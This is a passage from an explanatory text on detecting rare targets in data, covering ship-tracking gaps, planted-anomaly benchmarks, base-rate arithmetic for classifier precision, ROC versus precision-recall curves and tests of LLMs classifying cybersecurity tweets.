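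The model predicted reception correctly more than 99.5% of the time. The researchers couldn't measure how well it found deliberate shutdowns, because no dataset of confirmed ones existed. The test covered 4.5 million tracks, half of which ended in silence, and the system flagged 8,868 of those 2.25 million silences. Each flag could be a deliberate shutdown or a wrong prediction, typically because the signal was lost for a reason the model doesn't account for, such as bad weather.

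The researchers did find one convincing group among the flagged cases. About 50 fishing vessels had gone silent 10 to 20 times during the year, sometimes for several days, next to Argentina's exclusive economic zone (EEZ), the waters up to about 200 nautical miles from shore where a state controls fishing. The vessels anchored at Montevideo before and after. A 2021 report by the conservation group Oceana described the same behaviour. This is good evidence that the detector can find real shutdowns, but it doesn't show what share of the other flags were correct.

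### Which gaps are deliberate?

*Detecting suspicious activities at sea* (Ford, Peel and colleagues, 2018) gives three basic causes of gaps in ship tracking data: too many ships transmitting in one place, poor equipment on the ship or at the receiver, and deliberate disabling. Reception also requires a satellite overhead or a direct line of sight to a coastal station, so long gaps are common even among ships that never turn off their transmitters.

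Global Fishing Watch, a nonprofit organisation that publishes ship-tracking data, records every gap of more than six hours and then applies filters. According to Global Fishing Watch's *Gaps*, it classes a gap as probable disabling only if the gap

- lasts at least 12 hours, because the number of satellites overhead varies a lot over shorter periods;
- starts at least 50 nautical miles from shore, away from crowded waters and the edge of coastal reception;
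- starts where satellites normally receive more than ten positions a day from a ship;
- follows a 12-hour period in which satellites received at least 14 positions from that ship.

The cargo ship's 30-hour gap would pass the filters if it began 220 miles from shore, in an area with good reception, after satellites had received 40 positions in 12 hours. The filters would reject the same gap if it began 30 miles from shore, even if the captain had switched the transmitter off. They also depend on a map of reception quality that Global Fishing Watch has not updated for data after 2020, although satellite reception has improved considerably since.

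Welch, Clavelle and colleagues (2022), in *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels*, developed these rules and tested them on labelled gaps, using AIS data from another satellite company. Precision was 86% and the false-positive rate was 3.72%. The researchers chose the rules with the highest F0.5 score, a variant of F1 that gives precision more weight. That score was 0.739, which, with 86% precision, implies a recall of only about 47%. The rules therefore probably missed around half of the deliberate gaps in the test, in addition to those the earlier filters had excluded.

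The rules flagged 55,368 suspected cases of disabling among fishing vessels from 2017 to 2019. These gaps hid up to 6% of the vessels' activity in waters more than 50 miles from shore. More than 40% of the vessels there had at least one suspected case.

Some AIS disabling was clearly connected with crime. The *Oyang 77* disabled its AIS nine times next to Argentina's EEZ before the coast guard caught it and charged it with illegal fishing. But Welch and colleagues also found many gaps among tuna vessels in areas with pirates, where a captain has good reason to hide. American trawlers off Alaska probably switched theirs off to hide good fishing grounds from competitors. The US authorities could still follow them through a separate tracking system.

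Technical causes can account for most unseen fishing activity. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* attributes only 11% to 16% of it to deliberate disabling.

### Checking the signals against radar

Radar can reveal a ship whose transmitter is off. *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar* (Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues, 2022) compared 24 radar images of the Indian and Pacific Oceans with AIS records. The images contained 493 vessels, of which 391 could be matched to a ship that was broadcasting and 102 could not.

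Matching is difficult because a ship's last signal may be hours older than the image. The researchers used past AIS data to calculate where each ship was likely to have moved in the meantime. Radar also missed about a quarter of the vessels that were broadcasting in the area. It detected more than 90% of 60-metre vessels but only about 20% of 20-metre ones. After allowing for these misses, the researchers estimated that 32% to 40% of fishing vessels in the Indian Ocean area, and 10% to 12% in the Pacific area, were not broadcasting. Many may have broken no rule, since the international requirement to carry AIS exempts fishing vessels.

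Paolo and colleagues extended the comparison to coastal waters worldwide between 2017 and 2021. They found that 72% to 76% of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21% to 30% of other vessels. They estimated that at most about 2% of radar detections were false. Poor reception made the results harder to interpret than false detections did. Most of the untracked transport and energy vessels in Asia were in areas where satellites receive AIS badly, so many may have been broadcasting normally.

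### A meeting as an unusual link

Software has to detect the cargo ship's meeting with the fishing vessel before it can score the meeting. Global Fishing Watch's *Datasets and Code* defines an encounter as two vessels that stay within 500 metres of each other for at least two hours, at less than two knots and at least 10 kilometres from an anchorage. Some of the positions are estimates, because the software fills in the time between signals at ten-minute intervals.

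The software can then treat ships as points in a network and meetings as links between them. Suppose there were 1,000 meetings between cargo ships and fishing vessels last year. This cargo ship took part in 20, and the fishing vessel took part in five. If ships met at random, the expected number of meetings between these two would be

20 × 5 / 1,000 = 0.1

A single meeting would then be only mildly surprising. A better model also uses data on where the ships operate, who owns them and which ships they have met before. If ships from these two fleets had never met, the expected number of meetings might be 0.001 and the anomaly score much higher. False alarms typically come from new but legitimate relationships, such as a new contract, or from new ships with no history.

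Miller, Roan and colleagues searched for such transfers of catch at sea in *Identifying Global Patterns of Transshipment Behavior* (2018). Inside Science reported that they found 10,233 meetings between a fishing boat and a vessel that collects catch. They also mapped 46,570 cases of loitering, in which a single ship behaves as if it might be meeting another. According to Global Fishing Watch's *Data Caveats*, a loitering ship may be undergoing maintenance or waiting for permission to enter a port.

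Even a correctly detected meeting may be legal. Welch and colleagues describe a fishing vessel that turned off its main AIS transmitter but left another on its fishing gear running, which revealed a meeting with a refrigerated cargo ship. The fishing vessel's flag state confirmed that a transfer took place. Both ships had permission, though an analyst might regard the hidden meeting as strong evidence of smuggling.

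### Why unusual does not mean relevant

A detector's score measures how unusual a record is compared with others, not whether it is relevant to the analyst's question. If the cargo ship's engine failed and a fishing vessel came to help, the ship could score highly for its detour, its speed and its contact with a new vessel. All three scores would come from the same innocent event. If real targets are also rare, unusual but innocent records can easily outnumber them in the queue.

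The comparison group matters just as much. A missing AIS signal is fairly unusual among large cargo ships but was normal among the industrial fishing vessels that Paolo and colleagues mapped. An analyst can make the score more useful by comparing a ship with its own past or with similar ships in the same area, and by leaving out features irrelevant to the question.

A target that behaves normally gets a low score, however important it is. If the cargo ship kept to its route, transmitted throughout and carried illegal fish loaded in port, its AIS track would contain nothing to detect. Bernabé and colleagues acknowledge that their system would have great difficulty with illegal activity that perfectly imitated standard behaviour. A model may also score a behaviour as normal because it is common in the training data, for example if many ships switch off AIS in the same place. The vessels near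 Argentina still stood out in 2020, but a model trained on several years of the same conduct might flag fewer of them.

### Tests with planted anomalies

Confirmed targets are so scarce that researchers often plant artificial ones and count how many the detector finds. The largest recent effort is HAYSTAC, a programme on human movement run by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), ODNI's research arm. ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023) announced it as a way to model how populations move and flag worrying departures from the pattern.

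IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2025) describes a contest in which teams simulate the daily movements of a whole population, insert the movements of people who carry out some specific activity, and try to find what the other teams have inserted. The goals are to detect 80% of anomalous activity and to generate activity so normal that detectors find only 10% of it. The 10% goal implies that people who know what normal movement looks like could hide from most detectors.

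Public datasets work in a similar way. *NUMOSIM* (2024) contains simulated people and two types of anomaly: single departures from a person's routine and recurring changes to it. The software may plant an anomaly by inserting a visit to a new place and shifting the times of the surrounding visits to make room. *Uncertainty-aware Human Mobility Modeling and Anomaly Detection* (2024) used a version with 20,000 people, 381 of them anomalous, and 3.43 million events, 3,468 of them anomalous. In *Urban Anomalies* (2024), simulated people choose where to go partly based on their needs, and some of the planted anomalies are people with abnormal hunger.

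Such tests are useful for comparing detectors because everyone knows where the targets are, but it is much harder to infer from them how a detector would perform on real targets. Someone planning an attack may not behave like a person with a simulated appetite. A detector may also learn to spot traces of planting, such as the shifted visit times, that real data would not contain.

False alarms are even harder to estimate this way. Real people behave unusually for innocent reasons, such as going to a funeral, losing a phone or driving around roadworks, but a simulation includes only the reasons its designers thought of. The designers also choose how common the targets are. The scoring counts every planted record that the detector finds as a success, so it can't show whether an analyst would have cared about that record.

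From 2011 to 2014, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent $35 million on Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), a programme to find insider threats, such as an employee who starts to leak secrets or a soldier who becomes violent. One of its systems, PRODIGAL, analysed emails, text messages and computer logs, and was meant to send analysts the five most serious threats each day. In one test, a separate team added invented cases of insider misconduct to real records of computer use at a company.

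Real records make the test of false alarms more realistic because they contain real employees' odd habits. But the misconduct was invented, and nobody could be sure that the other records were innocent. If a detector had found a real thief among them, the test would have counted it as a false positive. Even five reported threats a day comes to about 1,250 in a working year, far more than the number of traitors an organisation is likely to have.

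Another ADAMS project, at the University of Maryland, looked for a different kind of real misconduct, by vandals and other malicious users on websites such as Wikipedia and Slashdot. These cases were easier to confirm, but Wikipedia vandals act in public, unlike employees who steal secrets and try to leave no sign.

### Combining detectors with classifiers

The ship-tracking studies combine anomaly detection with classification. Global Fishing Watch starts with all long gaps in ships' tracking data, which are a crude type of anomaly, and uses rules to classify the likely cause. Paolo and colleagues first found unusually bright pixels, then used a neural network to reject the ones that weren't ships or structures. That network reached an F1 score of 0.97 on test images. Another network separated fishing vessels from other ships, with an F1 score of 0.91. As in OpenAI's two-stage system, the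 first stage needs high recall, so the detector's threshold has to be low.

Researchers at the security company Sophos found a different use for anomalies while trying to identify malicious command lines, the typed instructions that control a computer. Gelman and Bergeron (2025), in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, explain that anomaly detection alone often produces too many false positives for this task, because unusual commands are frequently the complicated work of a legitimate administrator. Simple, common commands are easier to label, so ordinary training sets contain few complicated legitimate ones, and a classifier tends to mistake those for attacks.

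The researchers therefore used anomaly detection to collect harmless examples. During January 2025 they processed about 50 million different command lines a day using three methods: an isolation forest, distance from cluster centres, and reconstruction error from principal component analysis. They removed near-duplicates and had an LLM, OpenAI's o3-mini, label the remaining anomalies as benign or malicious. Human experts checked a week of the results and found almost all the benign labels correct. The researchers then added the benign anomalies to the classifier's training data.

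They measured the effect with the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier scores a random malicious item higher than a random benign one. Guessing gives 0.5. On expert-labelled cases, mostly from real incident investigations, the method raised the AUC of Sophos's more sophisticated baseline from 0.61 to 0.89 and that of a simpler baseline from 0.71 to 0.77. A smaller-scale version, which used a sample of 4 million commands a day, raised the sophisticated baseline's AUC to 0.81 but barely changed the simpler one's.

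On another test, which used data from the three weeks after training, the sophisticated baseline had an AUC of 0.998 before the researchers added anything. The same classifier was not much better than guessing on the other test, which Sophos considers closer to what its deployed models encounter. The improvement resembles the Lincoln Laboratory's result with ordinary Twitter users. However, AUC averages over all possible thresholds, so it doesn't show how many false alarms an analyst would see at the threshold in use.

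Sophos has since extended the method to three types of data. *Three-headed dogs and long tails*, its announcement of an August 2026 conference talk, describes two separate LLM prompts, one that leans towards the label "malicious" and one that leans towards "benign". It reports high precision for both, so Sophos can now add unusual attacks to the training data along with unusual but harmless files.

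## What probability theory says about rare targets

Suppose the security team that searches forums for planned attacks runs its classifier over one million posts, of which 100 are relevant. The classifier has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%. It flags 95 of the relevant posts, along with 1% of the 999,900 irrelevant ones, which comes to 9,999. Its precision is

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

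The team has to open about 106 posts for every relevant one, even though the classifier is rarely wrong about either kind of post.

Bayes' rule gives the precision for any such case. Let π be the base rate, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. Relevant flagged items make up a share πr of all items, and irrelevant flagged items make up (1 − π)f, so

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds:

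odds that a flagged item is relevant = π/(1 − π) × r/f

Before any sorting, the odds that a post is relevant are 1 to 9,999. A flag multiplies them by r/f, which is 95. That is strong evidence, but it only brings the odds to about 1 to 105. The same classifier would do much better on richer material:

| Base rate | Correct flags per million posts | Wrong flags per million posts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
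| 10% | 95,000 | 9,000 | 91% |
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.01% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

This is why it mattered so much that the Lincoln Laboratory researchers assumed at least 1% of each source's documents were about cyber topics.

For half the flags to be correct, there could be only 95 wrong flags to match the 95 correct ones. The false-positive rate would have to fall to 95 / 999,900, or about 0.0095%, roughly a hundredth of the present rate. Better recall would hardly help. If the classifier found all 100 relevant posts but still made 9,999 mistakes, its precision would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

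### Why the ROC curve looks so good

Testers often summarise a classifier with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The AUC that Sophos reported is the area under this curve. The curve for the team's classifier passes through 95% recall at a 1% false-positive rate, very close to the top left corner, where a perfect classifier would be. Straight lines from that point to the two ends of the curve already give an area of 0.97.

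The base rate does not affect the ROC curve, because recall depends only on the relevant items and the false-positive rate only on the irrelevant ones. A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall, so the same point appears at a height of 0.009, near the bottom of the chart. The ROC curve includes the region where precision reaches 50%, but on a chart 1,000 pixels wide, that region lies within a tenth of a pixel of the left edge.

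Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, demonstrated the difference with simulated data. They started with 1,000 relevant and 1,000 irrelevant items, then increased the number of irrelevant items to 10,000. The ROC curves did not change, but at one point with 50% recall, precision fell from about 75% to about 25%.

They also tested five programs that look for a type of gene, on data with 111 real genes among 13,555 candidates. The program with the largest ROC area, 0.886, had an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.054. Another program had a smaller ROC area, 0.772, but almost twice the precision-recall area. (Guessing would give about 0.008, so neither was useless.)

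The precision-recall area is not always the better measure for rare targets. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found 424 papers claiming that it is, 167 of them without a citation. The paper proves that correcting a mistake in the ranking adds the same amount to the ROC area wherever the mistake occurs, but adds more to the precision-recall area if the mistake is near the top. The precision-recall area therefore suits a team that will read only the top of the list. For a team that must avoid misses, relevant items with low scores matter more, so the paper recommends the ROC area.

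They also proved that selecting models by the precision-recall area can favour groups in which relevant items are common. If a team's targets mostly write in Russian, for example, the selected model may perform better on Russian posts but poorly in a language where targets are rarer.

*Resolving power* (2023) notes that precision-recall curves are imprecise when the test contains few relevant items, which is common when targets are rare. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, defend the ROC curve as robust to rare targets. They are right that it describes the classifier accurately, but an analyst also needs to know the precision, which is the share of flagged items that are relevant. Anyone who has the ROC curve and the base rate can calculate precision with Bayes' rule, so a vendor who gives only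 the area under the curve has left out information the analyst needs for that calculation.

### Intrusion detection

Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this arithmetic to software that watches computer logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site where a few dozen users produce a million log records a day. If there are two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, then 2 records in 100,000 contain traces of one.

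With perfect recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of alarms would be real. With a recall of 70%, which Axelsson considered more realistic, 58% would be real. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the share would drop to about 2% even with perfect recall. Axelsson concluded that the main limit on an intrusion detection system is its ability to suppress false alarms, and that developers should compare the number of false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect.

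When Axelsson compared published test results with this standard, several detectors, including all the anomaly detectors in the comparison, had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high. Some systems came close, including the best of those that looked for known attack signatures. But that result came from simulated network traffic, which he suspected varied too little to cause as many false alarms as a real network would.

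Axelsson admitted that his base rates were subjective. His choice of unit also matters a lot, because an intruder who leaves traces in ten separate events gives the detector ten chances. If the detector has a 50% chance of catching each event, and its errors are independent, it will miss all ten about once in a thousand cases. The security team could therefore raise its threshold and look for hostile authors instead of hostile posts. But the errors won't be fully independent, because an author who uses unfamiliar slang in one post probably uses it in the others.

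Axelsson was more tentative about how people would react. He thought a security officer would soon ignore a system if half its alarms were false, but he had to rely on studies of power stations, paper mills and ships. Researchers have since run experiments on how false alarms affect analysts.

He also expected the problem to get worse, because faster computers produce more log records without producing more intrusions. The same can happen in open-source collection. If the forum team adds another million irrelevant posts, it gets another 10,000 false alarms and no new correct flags.

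### Searching for terrorists

Jeff Jonas, an IBM engineer, and Jim Harper, of the libertarian Cato Institute, made the best-known version of the argument as it applies to intelligence work in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006). The paper opposed using statistical patterns to pick terrorists out of the general population.

Jonas and Harper argued that terrorist attacks are too few and too different from one another to train a model. Companies that look for credit card fraud have thousands of examples a year, whereas major terrorist attacks happened once or twice every few years. They also rejected anomaly detection as a substitute, because everyone is unusual in some respect and a terrorist can try to act normally.

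Jonas and Harper's second reason was the number of false positives. They cited the law professor Jeffrey Rosen's calculation that a system with 99% accuracy, searching a population of nearly 300 million for the 19 hijackers of September 11, 2001, would identify some 3 million people as potential terrorists. They compared this with direct mail, where more than 90% of the people a company selects don't buy anything. A wasted letter costs perhaps a dollar, but investigating an innocent person takes up an investigator's time and intrudes on that person.

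They also described a real search by Hank Asher, who owned a data company. Shortly after the September 11 attacks, he searched commercial records for people with characteristics he associated with terrorism, including ethnicity and religion. His final list of 1,200 people included five of the hijackers, a precision of 0.4%. That is tens of thousands of times better than picking Americans at random. But Asher made the list after the attackers' identities and methods were known, so it is very weak evidence that he could have found them beforehand.

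Jonas and Harper wanted investigators to start from known suspects instead. The CIA already knew of two of the hijackers, one of whom was listed under his own name in the San Diego telephone directory. Several of the others shared addresses, telephone numbers or credit cards. This approach works by raising the base rate in Bayes' rule. If one in 50 of a suspect's contacts is involved in a plot, a classifier with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate would have a precision of 66% among those contacts.

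Tunkelang's *NRC Report* recounts that a US National Research Council report also concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal". Tunkelang replied that every such method produces false positives, and that the important question is whether it works better than the alternatives. Chatham House (2019) made a more favourable case, arguing that if prediction can direct attention accurately, fewer people need to undergo invasive monitoring. Much of this disagreement is about how accurate prediction can be, which also became the main dispute over SKYNET, an NSA programme that scored mobile phone users in Pakistan.

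### Ranking and further checks

Jensen, Rattigan and Blau gave the most detailed technical reply in *Information Awareness* (2003), which came before Jonas and Harper's paper and responded to earlier critics of a Pentagon data-mining programme. They objected that the critics imagined a system that gives each person a yes or no, treats everyone as unconnected, and goes through the data only once.

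A system that ranks items has no fixed false-positive rate, because the team can choose where to stop reading. If the forum classifier's 95 correct flags were all among the top 200 posts, the team could stop there with a precision of 47.5%. If they were spread evenly over all 10,094 flagged posts, the top 200 would contain about two relevant ones. Both rankings have the same recall and false-positive rate at the original threshold, so the 0.9% precision there doesn't show how useful the ranking is.

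Further checks can also raise precision. Suppose a second model checks the 10,094 flagged posts and has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%. If its mistakes are independent of the first model's, about 86 relevant posts and 100 irrelevant ones remain, and precision rises to 46%. But if half of the false alarms are news stories about hacking that both models wrongly flag, about 5,050 irrelevant posts remain and precision is 1.7%. A second check is therefore most useful when it draws on different evidence, such as the author's other accounts instead of the same text.

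Jensen and colleagues used links between people as their additional evidence. They simulated 1,000 groups of five people, and in 2% of the groups everyone was a target. Each person had four outgoing links, and on average two of them led to members of the same group. A first classifier scored everyone, and targets scored somewhat higher on average. A second pass averaged each person's score with the scores of the people linked to them. This raised recall at the same false-positive rate, because an innocent person who had a high score by chance usually had low-scoring contacts.

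In another version, the system collected links only for the 2% of people with the highest initial scores and for their contacts. Accuracy was lower than with all the links, but still moderately high. The system needed complete records on only about 10% of people.

The simulation shows that critics can't infer a system's final error rate from its first classifier. It is weaker evidence that the errors would become rare enough, because its base rate was 2%, while Jensen and colleagues thought that fewer than one person in 10,000 in the United States was a potential terrorist. They also said the method fails when the target acts alone, when the first classifier makes the same mistake about a whole group, or when the targets avoid leaving records of their contacts.

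Some rules avoid the problem because they produce almost no false positives. *The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited*, a blog post on network security, describes one that flags any outside computer that contacts many machines on a network. Every flag is correct because the rule defines such contact as a scan. An analyst still has to find out whether the scan was hostile, so the rule moves the uncertain judgement to a later step.

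### When a false alarm is worth it

Whether 0.9% is too low depends on what the mistakes cost. Suppose an item has a probability p of being relevant. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A, where A is the cost of a false alarm. Leaving it out has an expected cost of p × M, where M is the cost of a miss. The team should flag the item when

(1 − p) × A < p × M

which rearranges to

p > A / (A + M)

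*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more general form of this rule, in which correct decisions can also have costs. The costs can be measured in units other than money, such as hours wasted.

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for flagging a post is a 1/201 probability that it is relevant, or about 0.5%. It therefore makes sense to flag some posts that are almost certainly irrelevant. The security team's queue as a whole is worth reading, because discarding it would miss 95 relevant posts, which is as bad as 19,000 false alarms, and the queue contains only 9,999. If a miss were only 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the 95 misses would be equivalent to 4,750 false alarms, and the queue wouldn't be worth reading.

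This largely explains how Jonas and Harper can be right about terrorist watch lists without ruling out machine triage of forum posts. If a reader needs ten seconds to dismiss each post, the whole queue takes about 28 hours. At two minutes each, it takes 42 eight-hour days. A false alarm that leads to surveillance of an innocent person does far more harm than either workload.

The rule requires a true probability, so the team must first correct its scores for the base rate. Elkan proves that this correction is exact if only the base rate differs between the training data and the data being classified. If a model is trained on equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant posts, but only one post in 10,000 is relevant in use, a post needs a score of about 0.98 to pass the 0.5% threshold.

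Teams can also delay a costly response until they have more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes such waiting policies because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless.

### When the team can read only 500 posts

The cost rule assumes that someone can read everything above the threshold. If the security team can read only 500 posts, it should normally read the 500 with the highest probabilities. The appropriate measure is then precision at k, the share of the top k items that are relevant, with k set to 500.

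Suppose two classifiers both find 95 relevant posts in their top 10,094, but one puts 60 of them in its top 500 and the other puts 20 there. Their precision at 500 is 12% and 4%. Classifiers can differ this way and still have the same area under the ROC curve. In Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulation, two classifiers both had an area of 0.8, but one was clearly better at the top of the ranking.

With costs of 1 and 200, the better ranking also leaves fewer posts worth reading. Only 35 of the 9,594 flagged posts after its first 500 are relevant (0.36%), so reading all of them would cost more than it saved. With the poorer ranking, 75 are relevant (0.78%), and the team would have good reason to hire more readers.

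Precision at k has a ceiling when targets are rare. With 100 relevant posts, it can't exceed 20% at k = 500, however good the ranking is. Teams should therefore compare their score with the best possible value, and be careful when comparing scores from days with different numbers of targets.

### Losses between collection and report

Recall falls further at every step of the process. Suppose 100 relevant posts exist on the internet, and each step keeps the following share of those that reach it:

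| Step | Share kept | Relevant posts left |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 80% | 80 |
| Removal of duplicates | 98% | 78 |
| Translation | 90% | 71 |
| Classifier | 95% | 67 |
| Human review | 90% | 60 |

The classifier's recall is 95%, but the team ends up with 60% of the relevant posts. A perfect classifier would raise this to about 64%, while improving collection from 80% to 90% would raise it to 68%. The team may therefore gain most by collecting from more sites.

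Multiplying the shares is correct only if the testers measured each share on the posts that survived the previous steps. If they tested each step separately on all posts, the result may be too pessimistic, because the same difficult posts may fail at several steps.

### Searching the discards

Suppose that, to estimate recall, the team reads a random sample of 300 of the 989,906 posts that the classifier didn't flag, and finds nothing relevant. If a share q of the discards were relevant, the probability of this result would be (1 − q)^300. That probability falls to 5% when q is about 1%, so the team can say with 95% confidence only that q is no higher than about 1%. (The usual shortcut is to divide 3 by the sample size.)

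One per cent of the discards is about 9,900 posts, and the team has found only 95 relevant ones. The sample therefore barely narrows the range of possible recall, which could be anything from about 1% to 100%. To show that it had missed no more than 100 relevant posts, the team would have to read about 29,000 discarded posts without finding a relevant one. Even then, its recall might be only 49%.

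Sampling more heavily just below the threshold is more efficient, since relevant posts are probably more common there. If 300 random posts from the 10,000 highest-scoring discarded posts contain nothing relevant, the team has probably missed no more than about 100 in that group. The team still knows nothing about the posts that the classifier scored very low, which may include some from attackers who use entirely new language.

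The team can also collect relevant posts without the classifier, such as through tips from other companies, and check how many the classifier flagged. If it flagged 47 out of 50, the estimated recall is 94%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 83% to 99%. This takes far less reading, but it measures recall only for the kind of post that people find without the classifier.

### Unknown base rates and costs

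These calculations need numbers that theory can't provide. *The Base Rate Fallacy Revisited* suggests that the malicious share of a company's network traffic might be one in a million, one in a billion or one in a trillion, and assumes one in a million for the sake of argument. Its classifier has an area under the ROC curve of 0.987, with 99% recall at a false-positive rate of 10%. About one alert in 100,000 would then be real, or one in 100 million if the base rate were one in a billion.

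Measuring the base rate directly would require a random sample of all the material. When targets are rare, that sample is as uninformative as a small sample of discards. The rate may also change from day to day and from one question to the next. Once a system is running, the team can avoid part of the problem by reading a few hundred flagged posts and measuring precision directly. It needs an estimated base rate mainly when deciding whether to build or buy the system.

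The harm from each kind of error is even harder to establish. An hour of reading has a price, but few teams could say how much harm a missed warning does, and Jensen and colleagues noted that reasonable people disagree about how to weigh suspicion of the innocent against a failure to prevent an attack. The team can at least calculate what its current threshold implies. If it discards posts with a 2% chance of being relevant, it is treating a miss as at most 49 times as bad as a false alarm, and its managers can decide whether they agree.

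The false-positive rate also has to be measured by testing, and confirming a very low rate requires a very large test. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 10,000 irrelevant test posts, its true false-positive rate could still be 0.03%. In the million-post case, that rate would mean 300 false alarms and a precision of 24%. To rule out a rate above 0.0095%, the classifier would have to process about 32,000 irrelevant posts, all typical of those in daily use, without a false alarm.

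## Tests on labelled data and on analysts' real work

To use Bayes' rule, a team needs a classifier's recall and false-positive rate, which testers measure on items that people have already labelled. Researchers usually prepare a dataset, but a few use items that analysts sorted at work, and the results can be very different. On a prepared set of Twitter posts, GPT-4 wrongly marked about 2% of the irrelevant ones as relevant, according to figures in *Evaluation of LLM Chatbots for OSINT-based Cyber Threat Awareness* (Shafee, Bessani and Ferreira, 2024). On articles that Microsoft's analysts had triaged, the newer GPT-4o wrongly marked about 45% of the irrelevant ones as relevant, judging by the results in *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026).

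### Seven chatbots and 31,281 tweets

Shafee and colleagues tested whether general-purpose chatbots could replace models trained specifically to find security threats on Twitter. They used 31,281 tweets from 2016 to 2018 that other researchers had selected with keywords, such as "oracle", and labelled by hand. About 35% were relevant to the security of an organisation's computers. For each tweet, they used a script to ask the chatbot for a yes-or-no answer on whether the text was related to cybersecurity.

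GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each had an F1 score of 0.94. GPT4All, the best of the free models, scored 0.90, while Vicuna left 17,420 questions unanswered and scored 0.36. A specialised neural network by Dionísio and colleagues had scored 0.95 on the same data. It took 43 minutes to process the whole set, compared with almost 12 hours for GPT-4.

GPT-4 missed 941 of the 11,074 relevant tweets and wrongly flagged 444 of the 20,207 irrelevant ones. Its recall was 92%, its false-positive rate 2.2% and its precision 96%. If only 1% of the tweets had been relevant, its precision would have been about 30% at the same error rates.

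The chatbots did much worse at picking out names, which an analyst might need to do to find every post about one product. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.36 for organisations and 0.43 for product versions when the researchers asked about each separately. It was 0.10 when they asked for seven kinds of name in one prompt. The specialised network scored 0.94.

Part of this gap may arise because the questions didn't specify which names the labellers counted. When GPT-4 was asked for the organisations in "senator calls on us government to start killing adobe flash now tripwire", it answered "US Government, Adobe, Tripwire". Shafee and colleagues present this as an imprecise answer, but all three are organisations. The specialised network had learned the labellers' choices from thousands of examples, while GPT-4 had to guess them.

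### How a prepared dataset raises the score

Balanced classes have the largest effect on precision. *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification* (Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3, an LLM from Meta, on 150 relevant and 150 irrelevant tweets drawn from a public dataset in which only 13% of tweets are relevant. The model found 145 of the relevant tweets and wrongly flagged 56 of the irrelevant ones, for a precision of 72% and an F1 score of 0.83. With the dataset's natural mixture, the same error rates would give a precision of about 29% and an F1 score of 0.44.

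*Easy negatives*, irrelevant items that almost any model could reject, lower the false-positive rate itself, so Bayes' rule can't correct for them. One in the chatbot study was a tweet inviting people to learn about Oracle's "Internet Intelligence Map", which got into the dataset because it contained the word "oracle". Discussions of beer and astronomy were similarly easy for the MIT Lincoln Laboratory system to reject.

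Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of posts about unrelated subjects and 40% of posts that discuss security but contain no threat. If nine in ten irrelevant test items are about unrelated subjects, its measured false-positive rate is

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%

A team that collects only from security websites would see a rate close to 40%.

*Near-duplicates* can inflate a model's accuracy when its training and test data come from the same dataset. News of a software flaw spreads on Twitter through hundreds of nearly identical posts. If researchers split the posts at random, copies of the same message end up in both the training set and the test set, and the model can get the test copies right by memorizing the training ones. Suppose 400 of 1,000 test posts are copies of training posts. A model that classifies all the copies and 80% of the others correctly has an accuracy of 88%, but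 its accuracy on new messages is only 80%. Removing exact duplicates helps only a little, because a copy with a changed link or an added hashtag is no longer an exact duplicate. It is safer to put all the posts about one event in the same set.

Chatbots aren't trained on the dataset in this way, but their training data may have included it. Other researchers had published the labelled tweets years before Shafee and colleagues tested GPT-4 in August 2023.

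The labelling process can also remove hard cases. Kurniawan and colleagues had two security experts label 2,000 tweets, then dropped the 103 on which the experts disagreed. Llama 3.3 correctly classified about 90% of a sample of the remaining tweets. If it had classified only half of the 103 correctly, its accuracy on the full 2,000 would have been about 88%. The difference is small because the experts rarely disagreed. It could be much larger for a vaguer category, such as "possible preparation for sabotage".

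Choosing the prompt on test items has a similar effect. Shafee and colleagues refined their questions on a sample of the tweets, then ran the test on all 31,281. This probably made little difference with so many tweets and such a simple question. *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested how well LLMs turn malware reports into threat intelligence. It avoided the problem by adjusting the prompts on four reports and one attack campaign, then scoring the remaining 45 reports and four campaigns once.

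A dataset can also make a model look worse than it is. With the same prompt, Llama 3.3 had an F1 score of 0.92 on the tweets that Kurniawan and colleagues had labelled, 0.83 on the public dataset above and 0.72 on another, where it missed more than a third of the relevant tweets. Kurniawan and colleagues suspect that some of those tweets contained no concrete threat and so didn't fit the definition in their prompt. The original labels counted them as threats, so some of the model's answers may have been scored as wrong even though they followed the prompt correctly.

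### Exam questions

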